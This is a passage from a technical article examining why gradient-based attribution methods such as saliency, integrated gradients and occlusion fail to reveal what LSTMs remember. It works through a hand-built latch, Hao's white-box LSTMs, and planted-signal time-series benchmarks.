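| Gradient saliency | $2.9\times10^{-16}$ | 0.083 |
| Gradient×input | $2.9\times10^{-16}$ | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zeros, exact | 0.9575 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zeros, 100 points | $5\times10^{-11}$ | 0 |
| Occlusion with zero | 0.9575 | 0 |

Gradient×input ranks the first input highest only because all the others are exactly zero. If the last input is 0.1 instead, far too small to flip the bit, it scores about 0.007, and the first input's score is again negligible in comparison.

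Occlusion gives the right answer here, but a small later input can change that answer. Blanking out the first input leaves the neuron at 0, on the boundary between its two basins of attraction, where any later nonzero input can push it into one of them. If the second input is 0.01, the occluded network drifts up to 0.9575, and occlusion gives the first input a score of almost 0. If the second input is −0.01, the occluded network drifts to −0.9575 and the score is 1.915. Replacing the first input with −1 instead of 0 changes the output by 1.915 in both cases, because −1 is an input the network was built to handle.

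When all the other inputs equal the baseline, integrated gradients must give the first input 0.9575, because the scores must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output. This score is hard to estimate because the gradient at a first input of 0 is $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, and about 99% of the rise in the output happens before the input reaches 0.000005. With 100 evenly spaced points, a typical number in practice, the first point after the baseline is at 0.01, well past the jump, and the estimate is $5\times10^{-11}$. With −1 as the baseline, one of the 100 points falls exactly on 0, and the estimate is about 21,000 when the true value is 1.915. An accurate estimate would take millions of evenly spaced points.

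Anyone who checks that the scores add up will notice the error. A zero baseline puts the latch exactly on the border between two basins. Bengio and colleagues considered a state that stays on this border, but judged it so improbable that it would rarely matter.

### Does a zero derivative mean that the network has forgotten?

Some research on memory in recurrent networks uses gradients to measure what a network remembers. *Learning to Remember More with Less Memorization* (2019) proposes the norm of $\partial h_t/\partial x_i$ as a measure of how much input $i$ contributes to the state at step $t$. It argues that if the norm is zero, $h_t$ is constant with respect to $x_i$ and does not "remember" it. Le (2019) makes the same inference in *Memory and attention in deep learning*. *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis* (2018) differentiates the state of an LSTM language model with respect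 to words a few steps earlier, and uses the singular values of the resulting matrix to judge how much of each word the state has preserved.

The inference from a zero gradient to a forgotten input holds if the derivative is zero at every value between the two inputs being compared, but a derivative measured at one input describes only nearby values. In the latch, the gradient is tiny over a wide range of inputs around +1, but that range stops short of zero. First inputs of 0.5 and 1 lead to final states that differ by less than one part in a trillion, so the network has forgotten the size of the first input but kept its sign. The tiny gradient at +1 correctly reflects the loss of size, but it can't show whether the network kept the sign, because no small change to the input alters the sign.

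The singular values can be misleading in the same way. If a network's states have shrunk into two tight clusters, one for friendly openings and one for hostile ones, the singular values for the early words are close to zero even though the state still differs between the two kinds of opening.

One can instead measure memory by making a finite change to the input. *Inverse Approximation Theory for Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) examines how fast the effect of a sudden input change decays. A single input of +1 to the resting latch has an effect of 0.9575 that never decays, so this kind of test detects the memory that the gradient misses. The result depends on the test input, though, as the paper also stresses. The same +1 has no lasting effect on a latch that is already at 0.9575.

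### Integrated gradients as an answer to saturation

The latch is an extreme case of saturation, and integrated gradients came out of work on this problem. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) first examined an image network that recognised a reflex camera with a score of 0.994. Most of the pixels with high gradients were beside or above the camera. When the researchers blacked out those parts of the picture, the score rose slightly, to 0.997, so the network hadn't needed them. They then dimmed whole images by varying amounts. As brightness increased, the score typically rose while the image was still very dark, then barely changed. The gradient at full brightness therefore had little to do with how the network had reached its answer.

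They found plateaus in an LSTM as well. It was a language model, trained to predict the next word of newspaper text, and they gave it the first ten words of each of 20 passages. Instead of brightness they scaled the word embeddings, from zero up to their full length. In every passage but one, the predicted word's score started near zero, moved about in the middle and was flat by the time the embeddings reached full length. (In the exception, the predicted word was one outside the model's vocabulary.)

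For one sentence, "the shareholders claimed more than", they compared the two methods on the prediction of "than", to which the model gave a probability of 0.531:

| | the | shareholders | claimed | more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.181 | −0.136 | 0.189 | 0.661 |
| Gradient | 0.0007 | −0.0021 | 0.0054 | −0.0009 |

Integrated gradients attribute the prediction to "more", as an English speaker would expect, and the scores add up to 0.532. The gradient assigns a slightly negative score to "more" and a higher one to "claimed". Since "more" is the last word before the prediction, distance from the output can't explain its low score. Saturation can hide an input anywhere in the sequence, but in a recurrent network an early input passes through more squashing functions that can saturate.

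In the second example, the model had to predict "ual", the name of an airline company, which had appeared seven words earlier. Integrated gradients gave that first "ual" about two thirds of the total attribution. It ranked fourth by gradient size, behind "after", "halt" and "news".

These examples are suggestive, but they are only two sentences, and Sundararajan and colleagues judged them by whether the scores made sense, which assesses plausibility rather than faithfulness. Replacing the first "ual" with another company's name would have tested whether the model used it. They did run a removal test on 150 images. Blacking out the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients lowered the model's score more than blacking out those ranked highest by the gradient. They warned that the altered images look unnatural and that this alone might lower the score.

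They also suggested that saturation develops during training. Important features would have large gradients at first, then lose them once the network has learned the features well and the input lies far from the decision boundary. If so, low gradients would be most common for the inputs a network has learned to use most securely. This is still a hypothesis, but it is consistent with the latch, where a larger weight makes the memory firmer and the gradient smaller.

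Integrated gradients also have theoretical support. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* sets out two axioms from the later work of Sundararajan and colleagues. Sensitivity requires a non-zero score for an input if changing only that input from its baseline value changes the output, and a score of zero for an input on which the function doesn't depend. Implementation Invariance requires equal scores for two networks that compute the same function. Integrated gradients satisfy both. The plain gradient violates Sensitivity on any function with a flat top. In the latch it technically satisfies Sensitivity because it is $2.9\times10^{-16}$ rather than zero, but in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic it would round to zero after about 60 steps.

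### The choice of baseline and path

Integrated gradients scores depend on the baseline the input is compared with. For the latch with a first input of +1, the exact score is 0.9575 from a baseline of 0, 1.915 from a baseline of −1 and 0 from a baseline of +1. An input that equals its baseline always scores 0, so with a baseline of zeros, a reading of zero gets no credit, however much the network depends on it. Sarpong and Commey list sensitivity to the baseline among the common failures of attribution methods and want studies to report which baseline they used.

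With several inputs, the path matters as well as its starting point. Consider a function of two inputs that are only ever 0 or 1:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 6\,x_1(1-x_1)\,x_2$$

For every real input the second term is zero, so $F$ equals $x_1$ and the second input is never used. But on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) both inputs take fractional values, and there the second term isn't zero. Integrated gradients come to

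$$\int_0^1 (1 + 6\alpha - 12\alpha^2)\,d\alpha = 0 \quad\text{for } x_1, \qquad \int_0^1 6\alpha(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = 1 \quad\text{for } x_2$$

The second input gets all the credit, even though it has no effect on the output. The scores still add up to 1, so the usual check doesn't reveal the error. Occlusion gives the right answer for this function. The plain gradient also happens to be right, at −5 for the first input and 0 for the second.

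Made-up functions like this prove only that the error is possible. How likely it is in a trained network depends on how the network behaves along the path. Dimming a photograph produces another photograph, and the training images probably include some dark ones, but halving a word's embedding produces a vector that isn't a word. Sundararajan and colleagues speculated that scaling works because it switches on a network's units one after another, but their argument was mainly about ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The argument applies less easily to an LSTM, which is built from squashing functions and products of gates.

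### What the impossibility theorems imply

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, proves a general result of this kind for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on game theory, have both properties. The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of models, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. Under these conditions, someone who uses the scores to infer how the model behaves can do no better than guess at random.

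Suppose a function has one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Both $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ go from 0 to 1 between those points, so any complete method gives the input a score of 1 for both. But near $x = 1$, $f$ increases and $g$ decreases, so the score doesn't show whether a slightly larger input would raise or lower the output.

This worst-case result shows that the scores fail on some models, not that they fail on the LSTMs people actually train, so integrated gradients could still be right about "more" and "than". It doesn't address sequence position. But it does mean that, without some knowledge of the particular network, a high or low score from integrated gradients can't settle whether the network uses an early input.

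The theorem doesn't cover gradient saliency, because gradient saliency isn't complete. For small enough changes, the gradient is reliable by the definition of a derivative, and in the example above it distinguishes $f$ from $g$, with slopes of 1 and −1. But this reliability doesn't extend to the latch, where the change of interest isn't small. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs to answer it. To test whether the network uses its first word, for example, one would replace the word and look at the output.

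Other impossibility results concern correlated inputs. The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues rely on functions with many bends, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions if one group of features is correlated, and that scores for whole groups can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of collinear features can be both faithful and stable across different models. Neighbouring readings in a time series are often nearly identical, so both results favour scoring and replacing stretches of a sequence instead of single steps.

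A different objection to integrated gradients matters less when the question is what the network uses. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that they, like the plain gradient and LRP, give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model cancel out noise in another input. Suppose a recurrent network reads a patient's resting heart rate at the first step and subtracts it from a later measurement. The resting rate may be unrelated to the diagnosis, so a high score for it could mislead a doctor looking for signs of disease. But replacing the resting rate would change the output, so the network uses it and the high score is faithful.

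## Networks built by hand, whose workings are known

The latch is easy to judge because we can work out what it stores from its weight. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, applied the same idea to complete LSTMs, setting every weight by hand so that each network followed a known procedure. Hao then tested five attribution methods on them: gradient saliency, gradient×input, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion. The networks solved their tasks, but all five methods failed to give the expected explanations.

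The designer of a hand-built network knows which symbol changes which unit, and does not have to infer it from the network's accuracy. A trained network can reach perfect accuracy without using every informative feature planted in its data, though researchers usually assume that it uses them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image network on pictures with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% training accuracy while ignoring the objects in the centre. A saliency map that left the centre blank would have been right about this network, but a researcher checking it against the planted objects would have marked it wrong.

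### Three tasks and four networks

In Hao's counting task, the network determines whether a string has more a's than b's. Its cell state goes up by a fixed step at each a and down by the same step at each b, and the forget gate stays at 1.

The subsequence task is to decide whether a string of a's, b's, c's and d's contains ab, bc, cd or dc, possibly with other letters in between. Hao built two networks for it. The "counter network" has seven counters, four for the letters seen so far and three for the b's, c's and d's that complete one of the pairs. The "automaton network" simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads.

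In the bracket task, the network reads an unfinished string of nested brackets and outputs the closing bracket that must come next. For example, after "([]" the answer is ")". The network keeps each opening bracket on a stack until the matching bracket closes it.

Each symbol enters as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in its own entry and 0 in the others. Hao's saliency score for a symbol is the sum of the signed derivatives for all entries. In the counting task, these derivatives cancel and every score is zero, because a little more a raises the output by exactly as much as a little more b lowers it. Using the L2 norm instead would give every letter the same positive score at every position, which is correct for a network that gives all its letters equal weight. Gradient×input also avoids the problem, giving the a's positive scores and the b's negative ones.

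### The string aacb

The string aacb contains ab, so the correct answer for the subsequence task is True. Removing either a leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both makes it False.

In the counter network, each *a* adds 0.604 to the *a*-counter. When the *b* arrives, an input gate lets the *b* count only if an *a* has come before it. The gate's value is $\sigma(100h-50)$, where $h$ is the tanh of the *a*-counter, so it switches from closed to open around $h=0.5$. After two *a*'s, $h$ is 0.84 and the gate is fully open. The *b* then adds 0.604 to the counter for completed pairs, and the score for True is the tanh of that counter, 0.54.

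This design gives the following scores for the string. The last row shows how much replacing the letter in each position can change the score for True.

| | a | a | c | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Gradient×input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients from zeros | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Occlusion with zero | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Largest effect of a replacement | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.54 |

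Saliency rises along the string, and in Hao's heatmaps for this network it tends to be higher for symbols near the end. The scores rise because each derivative measures the effect of adding a little of some letter at that step, including letters that aren't there. Later positions have more letters before them, so more letters could complete a pair there. At the first step no letter can complete a pair. At the second and third a b would complete ab, which accounts for the 0.49 and the 0.50. At the last step the b itself contributes 0.31, and the other 0.69 comes from d, which would complete cd but doesn't occur in the string. The shrinking product of forget gates can't explain the rise, because the counters don't decay.

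These numbers have some meaning, since replacing the c with a b would raise the score by 0.30. But the first a has a saliency of 0, even though replacing it with a b would nearly double the score by adding the pair bc. That zero is a miss, one of the four cases set out earlier. The a's affect the answer only through the gate, which is so saturated that its derivative is practically zero.

Gradient×input drops the letters that aren't there, which leaves only the b. Integrated gradients comes closest to what a person would expect. The gate opens as the path scales the string up from zeros, and the two a's share the credit for opening it. Occlusion gives the a's almost no credit because when one is removed, the other still opens the gate. In accb, which has only one a, occlusion would give the a and the b the same score.

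The automaton network processes the same string by tracking which letters have appeared. The first a puts it in a state where a b would make the answer True. The second a changes nothing, the c adds the possibility of completing cd, and the b moves the network to a state that means True. Saliency, gradient×input and LRP all assign their whole score to that last b. They assign the whole score to the last letter of any string, because earlier letters affect the output only through saturated gates. In abaa, the second letter decides the answer, but the final a gets the whole score even though it can't change the answer.

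The stack network is the extreme case, saturating so completely that every gradient method gives zero everywhere. But the network does use its first symbol, since after "([]", replacing the "(" with "[" would change the answer from ")" to "]". Unless the output equals the baseline's, a map of zeros from integrated gradients means that the numerical integration missed the jump in the output, as it did with the latch.

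### How much saturation does it take?

To see how far these failures depend on saturation, Hao varied a parameter $u$ of the counter network, which sets the size of the counting step at $\tanh(u)$. The scores above are for $u=0.7$. Larger steps push the gate further into its flat region. The test string was accb, whose single a holds the gate open on its own. The design implies these values:

| $u$ | Score for True | Gradient×input of the a | Gradient×input of the b |
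|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.151 | 3.45 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.533 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.581 | 0.004 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.642 | 0.000008 | 0.25 |

The last three networks process accb in the same way, and in each of them removing the a would reduce the score for True to zero. Yet the a's saliency score falls by a factor of about 30,000 from $u=0.7$ to $u=1$, so these saliency scores don't show how much the output depends on the a.

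The network with $u=0.6$ gets accb wrong, so the networks in this comparison are not the "identical classifiers" Hao called them. In that network, one a raises $h$ only to 0.49, which leaves the gate 28% open. The score for True is then 0.151, below the score for False of about 0.25. Yet the a gets its largest gradient in this network, the only one whose gate is too weak to classify accb correctly. The latch has the same trade-off.

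### Removing letters in order of their scores

Hao also tested the rankings by removing letters from strings in the subsequence task, highest score first, until the network's answer flipped. A good ranking flips the answer early. The results are shares of the string removed:

| Order of removal | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible order | 42.7% | |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | |
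| Occlusion | | 52.6% |
| Gradient methods | | 95 to 96% |
| Random | 96.1% | |
| Gradient saliency | 97.8% | |

Even the best order has to remove many letters, because a long string contains many of the pairs. Removing every b and d, about half the letters in a random string, always works because a's and c's alone can't form any of the four pairs. Random removal does badly because it has to continue until very few letters are left. By a count of the possible strings, the average is 2.8, so removing 96.1% corresponds to strings of about 70 letters. The very short strings in the heatmaps are a fair reason for caution, but this test used longer ones.

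Saliency did slightly worse than chance in the counter network. One likely reason is that a letter that completes a pair lowers the score of its own position. The b in aacb contributes 0.31 to the derivative at its step, whereas an absent b would contribute 0.50, because tanh is flatter at the value it has reached than at zero. Saliency therefore tends to leave in place some of the letters that matter. The signed sum isn't the cause here, because all the derivatives for aacb are positive or zero and their absolute values would give the same scores.

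In the automaton network, the gradient methods did about as well as random removal, as would be expected if they score only the last letter and give all the others equal scores. Occlusion, which makes a finite change, came within ten points of the best removal order.

### Do trained networks work like this?

The obvious objection is that nobody uses LSTMs like Hao's. The failures above depend on gates such as $\sigma(100h-50)$, which act more like switches than like anything one would expect gradient descent to produce.

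Zhang and colleagues, who built image networks by hand for the same purpose, accept part of the objection. They write that scores measured only on designed networks might be biased, so they use these scores as a sanity check. If someone recommends an attribution method for any network of a certain kind, a single failure on a network of that kind refutes the recommendation, while passing proves very little. *Tracr* (2023), which presents a compiler that turns readable programs into transformer weights, similarly calls such evaluations "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". By this reasoning, Hao's result proves that an LSTM's saliency map can be blank even when an input decides the answer, but it doesn't show how often that happens in LSTMs that people train.

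Some evidence suggests that training doesn't produce the same solution as building a network by hand. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built an LSTM with three hidden units that recognises strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. It counts up and then down, using weights of 127 or more to saturate its gates so that the count doesn't leak. It made no mistakes when tested on every length up to 1,500 a's. They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The best one reached 77.3% accuracy and handled every string up to 72 a's, having seen at most 21 in training. At 73 a's its count had leaked, and it began to predict the end of the string one b too early.

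Lan and colleagues argue that better luck in training wouldn't have helped. The hand-built network and the best trained network fit the training data equally well, with a loss of 0.358. But with the mildest L1 penalty, a common penalty on large weights, the minimum loss near the hand-built network is 250, against 16.7 near the trained one. Training with such a penalty therefore moves the network away from the weights that produce hard saturation. Gradient saliency would also behave differently for a leaky counter. Its gates should keep more of their derivative, and if a forget gate below 1 causes the leak, some of the fading with distance reflects a real loss of influence. Lan and colleagues didn't compute saliency maps, so this account of the leaky counter's saliency is a guess.

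On other tasks, training does produce a finite automaton. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) studied the parity task, in which a network reads zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones so far is odd. They trained a simple recurrent network of 100 units on all sequences of up to ten digits and tracked its hidden states. The network started with only a few states and random outputs, then developed a separate state for each training sequence. These states then began to merge, and once they had formed a finite automaton, the network could solve sequences of any length, tested up to 10,000 digits. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on every possible future output.

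The two results are compatible. Parity needs only two states, while matching a's with b's needs a count with no upper limit, and it seems plausible that gradient descent learns parity much more easily. So Hao's automaton network may be more realistic than the counters. But van Rossem and Saxe's network used ReLU units, which don't flatten out for large positive inputs as LSTM gates do. Merging also doesn't determine the gradient by itself, because it describes what happens when a digit is 0 or 1, while the derivative describes what happens in between, where the network was never trained.

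Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, call Hao's networks "glass boxes". They instead trained "grey boxes", which are small LSTMs with perfect accuracy on tasks that leave little room for shortcuts. In one task, a string of up to 20 letters is well formed if its first two letters are identical, and a bad string differs from a good one in just one of those two letters. A network that labels both strings correctly must change its output when that letter changes, so it uses the letter under the definition adopted here. Perfect accuracy doesn't prove that the later letters have no effect on the score, which can be known only for a glass box.

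They scored interactions between pairs of letters rather than single letters. The simplest gradient-based score is the Hessian, the second derivative of the output with respect to both letters, which measures how much the effect of one depends on the other. It scored 0.93 for ranking the correct pair, where 1 means the pair always ranks first and 0.5 is chance. The pair was at the beginning of the sequence, with up to 18 irrelevant letters after it, yet there was no blackout like the one in Hao's automaton. On a bracket task, however, the Hessian scored 0.41, worse than chance, while removing pairs of brackets and substituting brackets of the other type scored 1.00. The plain derivative therefore also failed for brackets in the trained LSTM, though less completely than in Hao's stack.

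The choice of baseline mattered as much as the method. Integrated Hessians, which extend integrated gradients to pairs, scored 0.81 on the identical-letters task with a baseline of zeros, 1.00 with baselines taken from well-formed strings and 0.31 with baselines taken from bad ones. What worked on brackets didn't carry over to English. Zeros were a mediocre baseline for brackets but among the best when Jumelet and Zuidema applied the methods to RoBERTa, a large transformer, as it judged whether English sentences were grammatical. They call this the Attribution Generalisation problem and consider it open. The problem also applies to Hao's rankings, because integrated gradients nearly matching the best order in one LSTM with counters is weak evidence for recommending the method for film reviews.

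### Newer ways of getting known networks

Checking explanations against a model whose logic is known has since become a standard test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it as the "White Box Model Check". Most of the newer networks with known logic aren't recurrent. *Compiling to Recurrent Neurons* (2025) translates programs with loops into recurrent networks, but it does so to make the programs differentiable and proposes no test of explanations. Its neurons are also linear, so they lack the saturated gates that caused the problem in Hao's LSTMs.

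Since 2026 language models have been able to write network weights themselves, but the results look a lot like Hao's and are no more representative of trained networks. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the models wrote networks that play games. In one of these networks, the weights into the second layer were all in the hundreds, up to 1,000, so its units work as on/off switches. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) examined 21 language-task models from earlier work of this sort and found that 99% of their parameters were exactly zero. It also found that a single standard reinforcement learning update destroyed most of a written network's ability to play, which shows how far such networks are from anything gradient descent would settle on.

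A more promising approach is to keep the known program but train the weights. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) trains a randomly initialised transformer to respond to interventions on its internal parts as a transformer compiled by *Tracr* would. The resulting network has ordinary learned weights and a mechanism known in advance. The method has produced transformers of two to six layers in widely varying sizes. An LSTM trained this way to follow Hao's automaton could show whether saliency fails because of the automaton or because of the enormous weights Hao used to build it.

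## Planted signals in time series

Researchers can't look up the procedure a trained network follows, as Hao could for the hand-built LSTMs, but they can control what the network has to learn. If they generate the data and put the only difference between two classes in a known place, a network that tells the classes apart must use something in that place. Ismail and colleagues tested LSTMs with such planted signals in 2019, in the paper that named vanishing saliency.

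### A block of signal in noise

Ismail and colleagues generated each sample as a grid of Gaussian noise, with 100 features at each of 100 time steps. The noise had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They added 1 to every number in one rectangular block for the positive class and subtracted 1 for the negative class. The block ran from step 0 to 30 in one data set, from 30 to 70 in another and from 70 to 100 in a third. In further data sets, they moved the block from sample to sample or used three smaller blocks that covered different features at different times.

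Each number in the block is weak evidence of the class, but the block contains many numbers. The sum of five of them averages +5 for one class and −5 for the other, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so its sign gives the right class 98.7% of the time. A network can therefore classify very accurately while ignoring nearly all of the block, so a saliency map that leaves most of the block blank isn't necessarily wrong.

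### Two ways to score a map

For the measure they call Euclidean distance, Ismail and colleagues built a reference map $r$, with 1 inside the block and 0 outside, and compared it with the saliency $R$:

$$D = \frac{\sum_i \sqrt{(r_i - R_i)^2}}{\sum_i r_i} = \frac{\sum_i |r_i - R_i|}{\sum_i r_i}$$

(The square root is inside the sum, so this is really a sum of absolute differences.) Their other measure is the weighted Jaccard similarity, the source of the overlap scores quoted in the first section. By its published formula, it compares the map with the sample itself:

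$$J = \frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, R_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the input value, noise included, so the formula doesn't refer to the block at all. The inputs inside the block are only somewhat larger, with an average absolute size of 1.17 against 0.80 outside. The scores below follow from the two formulas for a block that fills 30% of the grid:

| Saliency map | Overlap $J$ | Distance $D$ |
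|---|---|---|
| 1 inside the block, 0 outside | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0.01 inside the block, 0 outside | 0.003 | 0.99 |
| 1 everywhere | 0.54 | 2.33 |
| 0 everywhere | 0 | 1 |

A map that is 1 everywhere has a higher overlap than the correct map, and a map with the right shape but small values has almost none. An overlap of 0.000 therefore means that the saliency was tiny compared with the inputs in nearly every cell. We can infer almost nothing from that score about where the saliency fell.

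A 2019 reviewer of Ismail and colleagues' paper had similar doubts. The reviewer called the reference value of 1 arbitrary, since a saliency above 1 inside the block increases the distance, and couldn't see why a saliency map should resemble the sample. After the authors replied, the reviewer understood the idea behind the measures and considered the measures and data sets the paper's main contribution.

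The distance is more useful than it looks. As long as no saliency inside the block exceeds 1,

$$D = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{in}} - R_{\text{out}}}{K}$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ are the total saliency inside and outside the block and $K$ is the number of cells in the block. A distance below 1 means that more than half of the saliency lies inside the block, and a distance above 1 means that more than half lies outside, however faint the map is.

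### The maps beside the accuracies

Each entry gives the network's accuracy, then the overlap, then the distance:

| Network | Early block | Middle block | Late block |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000, 1.006 | 98.6%, 0.000, 1.003 | 100%, 0.019, 0.985 |
| BiLSTM | 50.7%, 0.000, 1.004 | 53.2%, 0.000, 1.003 | 100%, 0.013, 0.990 |
| LSTM, max pooling | 99.9%, 0.002, 1.006 | 100%, 0.001, 1.004 | 100%, 0.002, 1.006 |
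| LSTM, mean pooling | 99.9%, 0.007, 1.024 | 100%, 0.038, 0.974 | 99.9%, 0.033, 0.997 |
| LSTM, attention over hidden states | 100%, 0.048, 0.973 | 100%, 0.048, 0.963 | 100%, 0.045, 0.973 |

The early block can't show that the plain LSTM's map is unfaithful, because a network that learned little or nothing from the block should have a blank map there.

The LSTM used the middle block, but the distance is above 1, so most of the saliency fell on noise. In the sample map Ismail and colleagues print for this data set, the saliency appears only in the last few steps, long after the block has ended. Saliency missed a signal the network used, which is the best evidence in the paper that the explanation is at fault.

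It is also the only such case for the plain LSTM. On four of the six data sets that Ismail and colleagues report (the early block, the moving block and two versions with three blocks), the LSTM scored within four points of chance. They took the better saliency map for the late block as a sign that saliency favours late steps. But the LSTM also learned the late block perfectly and the early one hardly at all, so the network itself has a position bias, at least in what it learns.

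The BiLSTM scored only 50.7% on the early block, even though its backward half reads that block last, which should make it as easy for the BiLSTM as the late block is for an ordinary LSTM. The code may have taken the output of both halves at the last time step, where the backward half has read only one step of input. This is a guess, but it would explain why the BiLSTM behaved as if it read in one direction. Whatever the cause, its blank maps for the early and middle blocks can't be used to judge saliency, because it had learned neither block.

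### Pooling gives a short path but not always a good map

The pooled networks are more informative because they solved the task wherever the block was. With max pooling, accuracy was at least 99.9% on all six data sets, but the overlap never exceeded 0.003. The distance was above 1 for early, middle and late blocks, so most of the saliency fell on noise even when the block came at the very end.

Max pooling gives the gradient a direct path to earlier steps, but only to one step per hidden unit, the one where that unit reaches its largest value. If a unit peaks after the block has ended, the gradient still has to pass back through the LSTM to reach the block. The low overlap may also be partly faithful, because a small change at any other step leaves the maximum unchanged. If the step with the largest value were replaced, another step would supply the maximum, which the gradient can't show.

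Mean pooling gives every step a direct path, but with only a hundredth of the weight. Its maps were better for the middle block than for the early one, where the distance was 1.024, the worst in the table. Attention over the hidden states gave the most even results, with distances between 0.963 and 0.973 for all three positions. A short path from the output to the early steps seems to help, then, but it doesn't guarantee that the saliency lands on the signal. (Ismail and colleagues' own remedy, input-cell attention, applies attention to the inputs instead.)

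### Handwritten digits read row by row

Because a solid block is a simple shape, Ismail and colleagues also tested the LSTM on images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The LSTM read each 28-by-28 image from top to bottom, one row per step, and had to tell the digits 1, 6 and 7 apart. Its saliency maps consistently faded towards the top of the image.

They regard this as a failure because the features that distinguish a 7 come early, in the bar across the top. The evidence is weaker than for the middle block. A 7 also has a slanted stroke further down that could separate it from most 1s, and the lower loop of a 6 comes late. They say they trained the network to convergence, but they don't report its accuracy or test the effect of replacing the top rows. If the LSTM had learned to rely on the lower half of the image, an accurate map would fade in the same way.

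### The 2020 benchmark

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) dealt with the accuracy problem by reporting results only for networks that classified more than 95% of samples correctly. They made 70 data sets by combining ten arrangements of the signal with seven kinds of background, including plain noise, noisy sine waves and autoregressive series, in which each value depends on the one before. Each sample was a grid of 50 time steps by 50 features. The signal was a large block in some arrangements and a small or moving block in others. In the "rare time" and "rare feature" sets, it filled less than 5% of the grid. In two further arrangements, the class depended on the signal's position, not its sign.

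The study compared ten attribution methods, including gradient saliency, integrated gradients and occlusion, with a random ranking. It tested them on an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network, which slides filters along the sequence and carries no state.

To test a map, they ranked the inputs by saliency, took the top ones that together held a certain share of the total, and replaced them with fresh draws from the distribution that had generated the data. Then they measured how far the accuracy fell, and repeated the test for shares from 0 to 100%. This is close to the definition of use adopted here, because a fresh draw is something the network could have met. (Half a block is not something it had met in training, but that seems a mild change compared with a grid of zeros.)

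They didn't want to judge the methods by this drop alone, so they also calculated precision and recall against the planted signal. With the inputs divided into high and low saliency at a given cut-off,

$$
\text{precision} = \frac{R_{\text{signal, high}}}{R_{\text{signal, high}} + R_{\text{noise, high}}}, \qquad
\text{recall} = \frac{R_{\text{signal, high}}}{R_{\text{signal, high}} + R_{\text{signal, low}}}
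$$

where each $R$ is the total saliency of that group of inputs. Multiplying the whole map by a constant changes neither number, which removes the worst fault of the 2019 measures.

However, this recall weights each missed input by that input's saliency, so an input whose saliency has vanished completely doesn't count as missed. If the signal covers 30 steps and the map is zero everywhere except the last of them, counting inputs would give a recall of 1/30, but the weighted formula gives 1.

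### No method clearly beat a random ranking on the LSTM

When Ismail and colleagues masked the inputs that each method ranked highest for the LSTM, accuracy fell in much the same way as when they masked random inputs. They concluded that the LSTM is very hard to interpret with any of these methods.

Vanishing gradients can't be the whole explanation, because some of the ten methods don't use gradients. Occlusion and feature permutation change an input and measure the effect on the output, and they did no better. One reason may be that the signal is redundant. In the large-block data sets, it covers more than 35% of the grid, or at least 875 values. If a network adds these up with equal weight, changing one of them has almost no effect for occlusion to measure.

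The masking test also works poorly on such a network. On Gaussian noise, accuracy would not fall below 95% until 94% of the 875 values were replaced. Even a perfect map of this network would look no better than a random one until more than 90% of the saliency was removed.

Not every trained network relies so evenly on its inputs. When Ismail and colleagues masked the convolutional network's inputs by gradient saliency, the area under its accuracy curve was 64.9 for the middle block, where 100 would mean that masking had no effect. That network must have depended on fewer values, or on some much more than others. For the moving block the area was 95.4, so masking had little effect. The LSTM's flat results could mean that all ten methods misjudged what it used, or that it used so much of the signal that masking in any order would lower its accuracy only slowly. The accuracy curves don't show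 which explanation is right.

A steep fall in accuracy doesn't prove that a saliency map is good either. In most cases, the methods that caused the steepest falls had the lowest precision and recall. This can happen if a method finds a few inputs that matter a lot and misses the rest, or if the network relies on only a small part of the planted signal.

### The right steps but the wrong features

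Across the four architectures, the methods were often better at finding when the signal occurred than which features carried it. If one feature at a time step had high saliency, almost all the others at that step did too, including those that were pure noise. For features, recall was very high and precision was very low.

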